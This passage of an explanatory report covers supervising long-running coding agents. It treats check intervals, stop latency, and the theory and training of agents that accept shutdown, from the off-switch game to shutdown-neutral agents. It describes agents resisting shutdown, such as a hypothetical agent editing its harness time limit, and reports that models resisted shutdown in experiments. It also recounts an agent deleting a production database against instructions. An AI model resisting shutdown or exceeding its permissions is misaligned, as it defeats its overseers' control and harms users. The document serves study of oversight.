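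Dropping these replies can also hide information. If a reply begins or ends with HEARTBEAT_OK and has no more than 300 other characters, OpenClaw discards all of it. If a model included the marker with a short warning about a failing test, the user would not see the warning. According to the documentation, alerts should omit the marker, but this works only if the model follows that format.

OpenClaw's heartbeat is also unsuitable as a watchdog. If the agent's main session is busy, the harness skips the heartbeat and tries again later. An agent stuck in one long turn would therefore receive no heartbeat when somebody ought to check on it.

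Each heartbeat also costs money, because the model may reread the whole conversation. A typical history is about 100,000 tokens, according to the documentation, so 16 heartbeats in an eight-hour night would use 1.6 million. Starting each heartbeat in a fresh session reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, or at most 80,000 for the night, but the model then has no access to the earlier conversation. Users can also restrict heartbeats to certain hours, which prevents messages at night but also stops heartbeats from waking the agent during an overnight run.

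### The delay between an order and a stop

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site Ifeng explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Each time a job requests more model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A monitoring model or a person can have that permission withdrawn, which makes the next request fail. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier approvals, which therefore work like very short leases. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

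If Control Room breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns, so an agent could not gain time by disabling Control Room. But a fault in Control Room can also halt every job that depends on it, including those that are working properly.

The speed matters because a model keeps acting until the stop takes effect. In September, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) had reported a far longer delay at the same company. At the data-center speed of 50 tokens a second, a model can write 450,000 tokens in two and a half hours but only 1,750 in 35 seconds. Even 35 seconds is long enough for serious damage, because a command to delete a database may take fewer than 50 tokens. A program the agent has already started might also keep running after the model's output stops, unless the harness kills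 it separately.

The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or a monitoring system has decided to intervene. If the migration agent makes a serious mistake at 12:05 a.m. and no alarm goes off, the engineer's first chance to notice it is the 2 a.m. report. If the engineer sleeps through that report and the next one, the mistake can grow until the harness stops the run at 6 a.m.

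## Models of how often an agent should be checked

The engineer in the overnight example asked for a report every two hours without giving a reason for that interval. A short calculation can justify an interval by comparing the burden of each check with the harm a fault does before somebody notices it.

### The basic trade-off

Suppose that each check costs K dollars of the overseer's time, that faults arise at an average rate of L per hour, and that a fault costs h dollars for every hour it goes unnoticed. With a check every T hours, checking costs K/T dollars an hour. A fault is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, so on average it lasts for half the interval, T/2 hours, before a check finds it. The total is

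hourly cost = K/T + LhT/2.

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the lowest cost:

T = √(2K / (Lh)).

The table assumes, for illustration, that a check costs $20, the agent makes one serious mistake every 20 hours (L = 0.05), and an unnoticed mistake costs $100 an hour.

| Check every | Checks, per hour | Unnoticed faults, per hour | Total per hour |
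|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $20.00 | $2.50 | $22.50 |
| 2 hours | $10.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| About 2.8 hours | $7.07 | $7.07 | $14.14 |
| 4 hours | $5.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| 8 hours | $2.50 | $20.00 | $22.50 |

With these inputs, the engineer's guess of two hours costs only 86 cents an hour more than the best interval. The cost changes slowly near its lowest point, so an interval twice or half as long as the best one adds only 25%. Because the formula takes a square root, an engineer who overestimates the fault rate by a factor of four will choose an interval half as long as it should be, and pay that same 25%. Rough guesses are therefore good enough, which matters because hardly anyone knows an agent's fault rate on a new codebase.

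If waking the engineer at night costs the equivalent of $160, the best interval is eight hours, so the first check should wait until morning. The engineer can also make long intervals safer by reducing h, for example by keeping the agent on a separate branch with a test copy of the database. If that cuts the harm from $100 an hour to $12.50, the best interval is eight hours even when a check costs only $20.

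The formula holds only if faults are rare enough that two seldom occur in the same interval (here, the chance of even one in 2.8 hours is about 13%). Faults must also arise and do harm at steady rates, and every check must find and end any fault. Longer logs take longer to read, but this doesn't change the best interval if reading time is proportional to T, because the reading time per hour of operation is then the same at every interval.

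### Young's rule for saving a computer's state

The same square root appears in a rule for how often a long-running program should save its state so that it can restart from the last save after a crash. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives the best interval as √(2 × save time × average time between failures). *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that researchers and practitioners have used the rule for fifty years.

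Young calculated that the best interval between saves was 21 minutes for an IBM 360/50 installation where a save took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart on average. Young assumed that operators notice a crash at once, so the loss is the work done since the last save. An agent's hidden fault instead spoils the work done from the fault until the next check. Both losses average half an interval, so the two problems have the same solution.

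An overnight run needs both saves and checks. If saving the agent's work takes 10 seconds and the harness crashes once every 20 hours, Young's rule gives a save every 20 minutes. Checks should be much less frequent, because a person's attention is far more valuable than 10 seconds of computing.

### Checks that miss faults

Overseers don't catch everything. If each check catches an existing fault with probability q, it takes 1/q checks on average to find it. The first check comes T/2 hours after the fault on average, and each further check adds T hours. The average delay is therefore T/2 + T(1/q − 1), and the hourly cost becomes

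K/T + LhT(1/q − 1/2).

If q is 0.5, a fault lasts three times as long on average as with perfect checks at the same interval. In the example, the best interval falls from 2.8 hours to about 1.6 hours, and the lowest hourly cost rises from $14.14 to $24.49.

A more careful check that costs $60 but catches every fault has the same lowest hourly cost, $24.49, when done every 4.9 hours. It is the better choice for an overnight run because it lets the engineer sleep longer.

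In this calculation, each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. But if the agent's reports omit the evidence, the engineer will miss the fault at 2 a.m. and again at 4 a.m., and more frequent reports of the same type won't help. Experiments on overseers can suggest realistic values for q and K.

### Faults that cluster or spread

Young noted that failures tend to cluster because operators think they have fixed a cause when they haven't, but he treated failures as random to keep the mathematics simple. Agents have a similar problem, since their errors can build up over a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes several ways this happens, including contamination (the agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it), drift away from a goal or plan, and cascades in which one error influences several later events.

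In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier errors help to predict later ones. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. They fitted it to logs of coding agents on GitHub and tested it on 78 other sessions from the same dataset, which contained 52 errors. It predicted the timing of those errors better than a model that ignored earlier errors. The same was true for failures in a second dataset of 950 benchmark runs. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, partly because the error labels for the coding sessions were provisional.

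If errors cluster, the interval should shrink after one appears. Suppose a mistake raises the fault rate from 0.05 to 0.2 an hour for a while. The best interval then falls from 2.8 hours to 1.4, and it can lengthen again once the agent has worked for some time without trouble. Yan and colleagues built a more elaborate version, in which control passes back and forth between a person and an agent, with a penalty for each handover. In simulations, a learned policy for switching did better than leaving either one in charge throughout. But they assumed that the overseer learns of errors promptly, which isn't the case when the engineer is asleep.

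Harm can also accelerate. Suppose a fault's hourly cost starts at zero and rises by g = $100 for every hour it goes unnoticed. The average harm per fault is then gT²/6, and the best interval is the cube root of 3K/(Lg), or about 2.3 hours. That is not much shorter than before, but waiting too long is far more expensive. Checking every eight hours would cost about $56 an hour, compared with $13 at the best interval. An engineer who suspects that mistakes will compound should therefore err toward shorter intervals.

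### Checks placed by step

Elapsed time is a crude guide to when an agent should be checked, because some steps are riskier than others. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models a task as a sequence of steps, each with its own probability of success. Small chances of failure add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 36% of the time.

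Zhou and colleagues based the model on watching eight people supervise agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually searched the history from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the later steps. A late check therefore adds time because the person has more history to search and the agent has more work to redo.

For each possible pair of successive checks, the model adds up the expected time to confirm the result, find the first error, redo the work and complete the rest of the task. An algorithm starts at the last step and works backward, choosing the best next check from each point. In a five-step example, the last two steps, which each succeed 85% of the time, share one check.

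In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, this schedule cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. The model applies to tasks whose results are clearly right or wrong, and it minimizes the user's time on the assumption that the user is available at every check. It would need an added penalty for waking someone before it could schedule overnight checks.

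### Single acts that no interval can limit

All these calculations apply only if a check can reduce the harm. Suppose instead that the agent deletes a database that has no backup, and the loss is $50,000 at once. If such accidents happen at rate L and each costs D dollars, the hourly cost is K/T + LD. The second term doesn't depend on T, so if this were the only danger, periodic checks would only add to the cost, and the cheapest schedule would have none.

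Yan and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. They consider permissions and separate environments the first line of defense, with supervision for the risks that remain.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for event-triggered checks before such acts. Where errors don't spread, an action is worth reviewing if its expected harm exceeds the cost of the review. A $20 check against a possible $50,000 loss is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 2,500. If the overseer would catch only half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,250.

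When unreviewed errors spread to later actions, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even if the expected harm from each one is below the cost of a review. In one example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. But this result is an average over many similar actions, so it doesn't identify the rare dangerous ones.

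### Periodic and event-based sampling

Event triggers can also be more efficient for gradual faults. Control engineers face a similar choice in deciding when to measure and correct a machine. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) analyzes a quantity that should stay at zero but wanders at random. A periodic controller measures and corrects the quantity every *H* seconds. An event-based controller resets it to zero as soon as it is a distance *d* from zero in either direction.

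Åström and Bernhardsson compared the variance, the average squared distance from zero, under the two controllers. For a standard random walk, an event-based controller that acts whenever the distance from zero reaches *d* will act every d² seconds on average and leave a variance of d²/6. They set d² equal to *H*, the periodic controller's interval, so that both controllers act equally often on average. The variance is then H/6 with the event-based controller and (3 + √3)H/6, about 4.7 times as large, with the best conventional periodic controller.

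Part of that advantage comes from the sudden reset, which the conventional controller cannot make. When Åström and Bernhardsson gave the periodic controller the same ability, its variance was H/2, still three times that of the event-based controller. Periodic corrections often come when the quantity is already near zero, and sometimes long after it has moved far away. The advantage was even greater at long intervals in unstable systems, where a deviation tends to grow by itself.

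These ratios apply to a system with one measurable quantity, random disturbances and instant detection. An agent's mistakes rarely fit that description. The harness can measure failing tests or spending almost continuously with little overhead, but it can't measure how far the agent has misunderstood its instructions. A fault that changes none of the measured quantities will never trigger a check, so periodic checks are still useful as a backstop.

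Too many alerts are another practical problem. *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* notes that real event-based systems need a minimum time between events, and finds that systems with this limit can still outperform periodic ones. An agent could similarly collect minor alerts for half an hour before sending them, as long as a dangerous action still stops the run immediately.

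### Neglect time and fan-out

An overseer with several agents also has to divide attention among them. Robotics researchers studied this problem in the early 2000s. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes how a robot becomes less effective after a person stops paying attention to it. *Neglect time* is how long the robot's effectiveness takes to fall below an acceptable minimum, and *interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get the robot working well again.

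*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The ratio is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the original one works alone, and the 1 is the original robot. If a coding agent can work for 60 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of attention, an engineer can manage five such agents, because each takes up a fifth of the engineer's time.

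An engineer with a mixed team has to return to each agent before its neglect time runs out. Suppose three agents each need 15 minutes of attention, and two can work alone for an hour but the third for only 20 minutes. Attending to the first two takes 30 minutes, so the third will fall below the minimum before the engineer returns. The engineer can't manage this team, despite having free time in most hours.

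Longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach an obstacle. A more independent robot may also need more elaborate instructions. If an agent can work for two hours instead of one, but the engineer must spend 40 minutes instead of 15 preparing each assignment, fan-out falls from five to four.

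In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) measured fan-out, the number of robots a person can keep active at once, using simulated robots that searched mazes. Eight people competed for prizes, each with 18 robots available. On average, they kept 1.46 of the simplest robots active, 2.94 of a type that could bounce off obstacles, and 5.11 of a type that could plan a route around them. Olsen and Wood estimated the effort of an interaction by dividing each robot type's average activity time by its fan-out. The estimates were similar for all three types, as expected with identical controls.

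Their first method of measuring neglect time gave values that were too high. They had let each robot run alone until it stopped making progress, but users intervened sooner. Users saw dead ends ahead and often set short goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve problems by themselves. The equation also fit less well when people could barely manage one robot, and larger teams appeared to require extra time for monitoring and switching. An engineer who estimates fan-out from how long agents can run unattended will probably overestimate it for the same reasons. The maze robots were easier to supervise than a coding agent in one respect, because a robot that needed help stopped moving.

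### Electric Elves

In the models so far, the overseer always responds. Electric Elves, an office system at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, had to work even when people didn't respond. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes its use by a research group in 2000. Each user had a software agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations.

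The first version learned from examples when to ask its user and when to act alone. If it asked, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues sat in a meeting room while an agent waited for an absent user to say whether to start without them. The researchers then added a time limit, after which Friday made the decision itself if the user had not replied within five minutes. This helped at first, but in continuous use it led to serious mistakes:

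- One agent canceled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too broadly from its training examples.
- Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, after a time limit expired.

The time limit kept the agent from waiting forever, but it did so by leaving the decision to the agent, which often decided badly. The wait was also five minutes whether a mistake would be trivial or embarrassing.

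Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of asking, waiting and acting. They write H for giving the human control and A for letting the agent decide, so the five-minute rule is H(5)A. A third action, D, changes the schedule to allow more time, for example by delaying the meeting. In the sequence HDHA, the agent asks, delays the meeting, gives the user more time to answer, and then decides.

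To compare sequences, they calculated an expected value from the quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, and the rising cost of keeping others waiting. For "ask until time T, then act", it is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_user − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) · [Q_agent − W(T)].

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the value of a decision and W(t) is the loss from waiting until t. This version treats decision quality as constant. The first part applies when a reply arrives in time, and the second applies when no reply arrives and the agent decides for itself. Delaying the meeting reduces W but causes a separate loss.

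The agent should take back control when the expected loss from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of having the user decide instead of the agent. Delays are most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who is unlikely to answer probably won't use it.

The researchers estimated that users took five minutes on average to respond at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. With these and other estimates, the model gave the following values, in arbitrary units:

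| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The very large negative numbers come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only their sign is informative. The other columns show why one fixed rule failed. Asking before acting was far better than acting at once when the user was in the office, but it gained nothing for the large meeting when the user was away.

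In the working system, Friday chose its next action with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when outcomes are uncertain. The model included the user's location, the time until the meeting and any earlier delays. The researchers barred Friday from delaying the same meeting a fourth time, and users could forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime.

Scerri and colleagues report that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and never repeated any of the four serious mistakes. There was no control group, and the researchers were among the ten users, so this is better evidence that the method was workable than that it was optimal. The method was sometimes more elaborate than necessary. For choosing presenters, where conditions varied little, a three-line program could ask for a while and then act, and it closed the bidding at nearly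 the same time as the full method.

The migration agent could use a similar sequence for its 3 a.m. question about the unused module. Suppose an idle agent costs $30 an hour in lost progress and the engineer's answer is worth $60 more than the agent's own choice. Waiting until 6 a.m. would cost $90, so the agent should not simply stop. It could send the question and work on other modules first, which is its low-cost equivalent of delaying the meeting. At 10:05 p.m., when a reply might take five minutes, waiting would cost only $2.50. For a question about deleting the production database, the sequence should end in H, not A.

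## Theory of agents that accept being stopped

A check or a timer limits harm only if the agent does not work against it. OpenAI forbids its models to evade shutdown. Researchers have studied mathematically why an agent might try to do so and how training could remove the reason, mostly for agents much simpler than language models.

### Why an agent might avoid a stop

Suppose developers trained the migration agent to maximize the number of files it migrates. At 5:50 a.m. it has 30 files left and time for two. If it could spend five minutes editing the harness's settings to move the limit to noon, it would finish all 30. Its goal does not mention survival, but it can't migrate files after it is stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Stuart Russell's short version of this argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

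Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the argument proves as much as its proponents think. An agent may have several goals, and its respect for what people want may outweigh its preference for finishing the work. An agent could also prefer to keep working but stop when asked, as Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. The request changes the situation, partly because it is evidence that continuing would do harm. Some researchers have proved that most possible goals favor avoiding shutdown, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that such results reveal little about how a particular agent will behave. Some leading language models have resisted shutdown in artificial experimental settings, and clearer instructions usually reduced or eliminated the resistance.

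An agent may therefore resist being stopped, but this isn't inevitable. Several proposals try to remove the incentive to resist, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on its other goals.

### Safe interruptibility

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how a person can interrupt such an agent during learning without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

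In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in to keep it dry, so the robot earns nothing. These interruptions make outdoor work look worse than it is, and the robot may learn to stay inside, which the person did not intend.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior instead of an event in its environment. Their scheme has three parts:

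- I(h), a number from 0 to 1, sets how likely an interruption should be after the history h, for example 1 after someone presses a button.
- θₜ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect at step t.
- π_INT is the policy the agent follows during an interruption, such as standing still.

If π is the agent's normal policy, it takes action a with probability

θₜ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h).

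The cap is needed because an agent that always stopped at the same point could never learn what lies beyond it. The cap must rise toward 1 so that the button eventually works almost every time. A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some sequence of caps rising toward 1 lets the policy converge to the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

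A two-state example shows how an agent can fail this test. A reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier. In state 1, the agent can earn 0.9 at every step and stay there, or earn 1 and move to state 2. In state 2 it can earn another 1, but an interruption there can force it to take an action worth 0. Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, more than the 1.8 from staying in state 1. If interruptions take effect in state 2 at least half the time, the route through state 2 is worth at most 1.75. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task will therefore stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

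Whether an agent makes this mistake depends on its learning algorithm. Two standard ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of estimated values Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate toward a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state and γ is the discount on later rewards (0.5 in the example). Q-learning uses the best action available in the new state, whatever the agent does there, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate for the step that led to it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even a forced one, so interruptions affect its estimates and the agent learns to stay in state 1. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by changing only its update, which now uses an action drawn from the agent's normal policy instead of the forced one.

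The proofs for these algorithms assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action infinitely often. An agent migrating a codebase meets none of these conditions. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods can pass the test. These methods adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of values, and developers commonly use them to train language models.

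A shutdown timer adds another difficulty because a safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption will come. It might start a twenty-minute build at 5:50 with a stop due at 6:00. Orseau and Armstrong considered an agent that people stop at 2 a.m. every night. They wanted it to prepare for the stop as well as accept it, and thought this might need "a completely different solution".

### The off-switch game

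Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. In their game, the robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the migration agent is about to delete the module that nothing seems to use. In arbitrary units, the deletion is worth +10 if the module is dead code, which has probability 0.8, and −20 if something still depends on it, which has probability 0.2. Deleting it immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the agent asks first, a reliable engineer would allow the deletion only if the module is dead code, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. Asking is better if the delay reduces that value by less than 4.

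Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always decides correctly and waiting does no harm, asking is never worse than acting or switching off. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot benefits because the person's decision carries information about U. If that decision were unrelated to U, asking could never beat the better of the other two options.

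People make mistakes, however. If the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e,

which beats acting only if e is below one third. With a delay that costs c, the agent should ask only if c is less than 4 − 12e. If idle time costs 1 an hour and the question comes up at 3 a.m., waiting until 6 a.m. costs 3. That is worthwhile with an engineer who never errs, but not with one who errs a tenth of the time, since the limit is then 2.8.

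The value of asking also depends on which kind of error the engineer makes. If the engineer approves every request, asking is worth 4, the same as acting, so the agent gains nothing from the delay. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and who approves an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). The person is less reliable when β is larger. With β = 10, the engineer would reject the good deletion 27% of the time but approve the bad one only 12% of the time, and asking would be worth about 5.4.

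For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the benefit of asking:

benefit = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person approves, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly approval depends on the action's value. The second is the loss from being overruled at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

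### Overconfident agents and other sources of information

An overconfident agent will ask too rarely. The table repeats the deletion example for different estimates of the chance that the deletion is good.

| Agent's estimate | Value of acting | Value of asking a reliable person | Delay cost at which asking stops paying | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
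| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

Suppose the true chance is 80%, the agent's estimate is 99%, and the engineer errs 5% of the time. Asking would be worth 7.4 on average, but the agent calculates that acting is better, so it acts and gets an average of 4. An agent that is certain of U should defer only to a person who never errs. Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is certain and wrong would also refuse to defer to a competent engineer who occasionally errs.

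Developers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless at choosing what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

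The game also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both the agent's calibration and what information it can get elsewhere. For the unused module, another source can be harmless, since the agent could search the code for references instead of asking. Using the same reasoning to ignore an order to stop would be dangerous.

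The theorem can't guarantee that a language-model agent will accept a stop, because these agents have no explicit probability distribution over what their overseers want and might have goals other than the overseer's benefit. Its arithmetic is still useful for deciding when the agent should ask, if someone can estimate the stakes and the overseer's error rate.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

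*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a safeguard for agents whose goals turn out to be wrong. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, where a *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent up to shutdown. In the paper, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

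This lack of preference is more robust than a tie. If a short run and a long run had equal value, one more migrated file in the long run would give the agent a reason to run longer. Under Thornley's condition, no improvement, however large, creates a preference between runs of different lengths.

Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown at random. He reasons that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, so every option gives some probability to each possible length. He argues that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability from one length to another, just as a customer with no preference among ice cream flavors wouldn't bribe the server to rig a wheel that picks one. Thornley calls this *Neutrality* and proves it from the condition on trajectories and some assumptions about competent choice.

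In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent allows it.

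This works only if resisting uses up resources, such as time or computing power, and Thornley thinks it almost always does. An exception is when the agent resists by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. A migration agent could similarly overwrite the script that enforces its time limit. Several independent ways to stop the agent would make such accidents less dangerous.

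Neutrality doesn't determine which option an agent should choose when one is better for short runs and the other for long ones. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up an option's utility for each possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is. For example, an agent might choose between $1 now and $3 later, which it gets only if it is still running. Taking the $1 gives 1 + 1 across the short and long runs, while waiting gives 0 + 3, so the agent waits.

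The same rule can cause trouble near a deadline. Suppose that at 5:40 a.m. the migration agent can either save its work, which is worth 1 whenever the run ends, or start a change worth 3 if the run continues past 6:00 and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights on the two run lengths, the sum is 2 for saving and 3 for starting the change, so the agent starts the change even if there is a 99% chance that the run will be stopped at 6:00. Thornley shows that training could give different lengths different weights, but for an overnight run those weights would have to change with the engineer's deadline.

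### Training tests

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to train this behavior and tested it on simple agents. The agent plays the same game repeatedly with no memory of earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same run length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in rounds 1 and 2. In round 3, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9 and a short run multiplies it by 1.11. Since the agent can't remember its choices, it can vary them only by choosing at random. Dividing by m removes the advantage that long runs have from offering more coins.

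In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural network agents on small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. On grids they had not seen in training, the agents collected about three quarters of the coin value available for the run length they chose. That was 11% or 18% more than conventionally trained agents collected, depending on the algorithm. Their choice of run length scored 0.75 or 0.77 for randomness, where an even split between two lengths scores 1.

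A later version of the work, *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, includes tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a short run and a long run, with a good and a bad option for each. On new types of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and both models almost always chose the better option of a given length.

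A harder test used 500 prompts of a kind absent from training. The model could make a later shutdown more likely, which raised its expected score but lowered its score for each given length, as in the paperclip example. Before training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. For each model, the share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from more than half to less than 1%.

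These are large changes, but a fully neutral agent would never make that choice. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, in which the model was told it could influence a human overseer, the rate fell only from 91% to 47%. The larger Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so didn't lower its score for any length or improved its score for each one, so it had not learned exactly the intended pattern. All these models answered multiple-choice questions rather than working for hours with tools and a real time limit.

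### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. Suppose a game lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. A conventional agent presses it to collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that not paying leaves him richer whether or not he is jailed, and forgets that it also makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection, about a driver who can pay $10 to have a parked car protected. Paying makes sense because the driver would rather lose $10 than find the windshield smashed, while a neutral agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one. That makes the agent consistent, but it still collects fewer coins. For an overnight run, that loss seems acceptable, because the engineer should decide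 whether to extend the deadline.

Recklessness is a more serious problem. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 for its user legally or steal $2. Theft brings a 99% chance of early shutdown, compared with 1% for honest work, and an agent that keeps running earns another $100. On average, honest work earns $100 and theft earns $3. But for any given run length, theft earns $1 more, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley responds that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value honesty. Retraining would not undo damage already done, such as the deletion of a production database overnight. The threat of a stop does not deter a neutral agent, so the harness still has to block dangerous actions in advance.

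Another gap is that the condition on trajectories doesn't by itself keep an agent from creating sub-agents that resist shutdown, as a defender of *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice* concedes in a comment on the paper. Exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing. People would therefore probably notice, though this is less reassuring when the agent runs while they are asleep.

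These trained behaviors must also hold up in situations that training didn't cover. One theorem predicting that agents will resist being stopped assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible because modern models learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either. Thornley expects neutrality to generalize better than full agreement with human values because it is a much simpler condition, but researchers haven't yet tested that comparison.

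Developers would also have to define shutdown carefully. Thornley suggests defining it as the receipt of a specific signal, so that a neutral robot still tries to avoid being hit by a car. But a harness that enforces a limit may just stop calling the model, which sends no signal. A neutral agent could treat that cutoff as an accident worth avoiding, unless developers had counted it as a shutdown in training.

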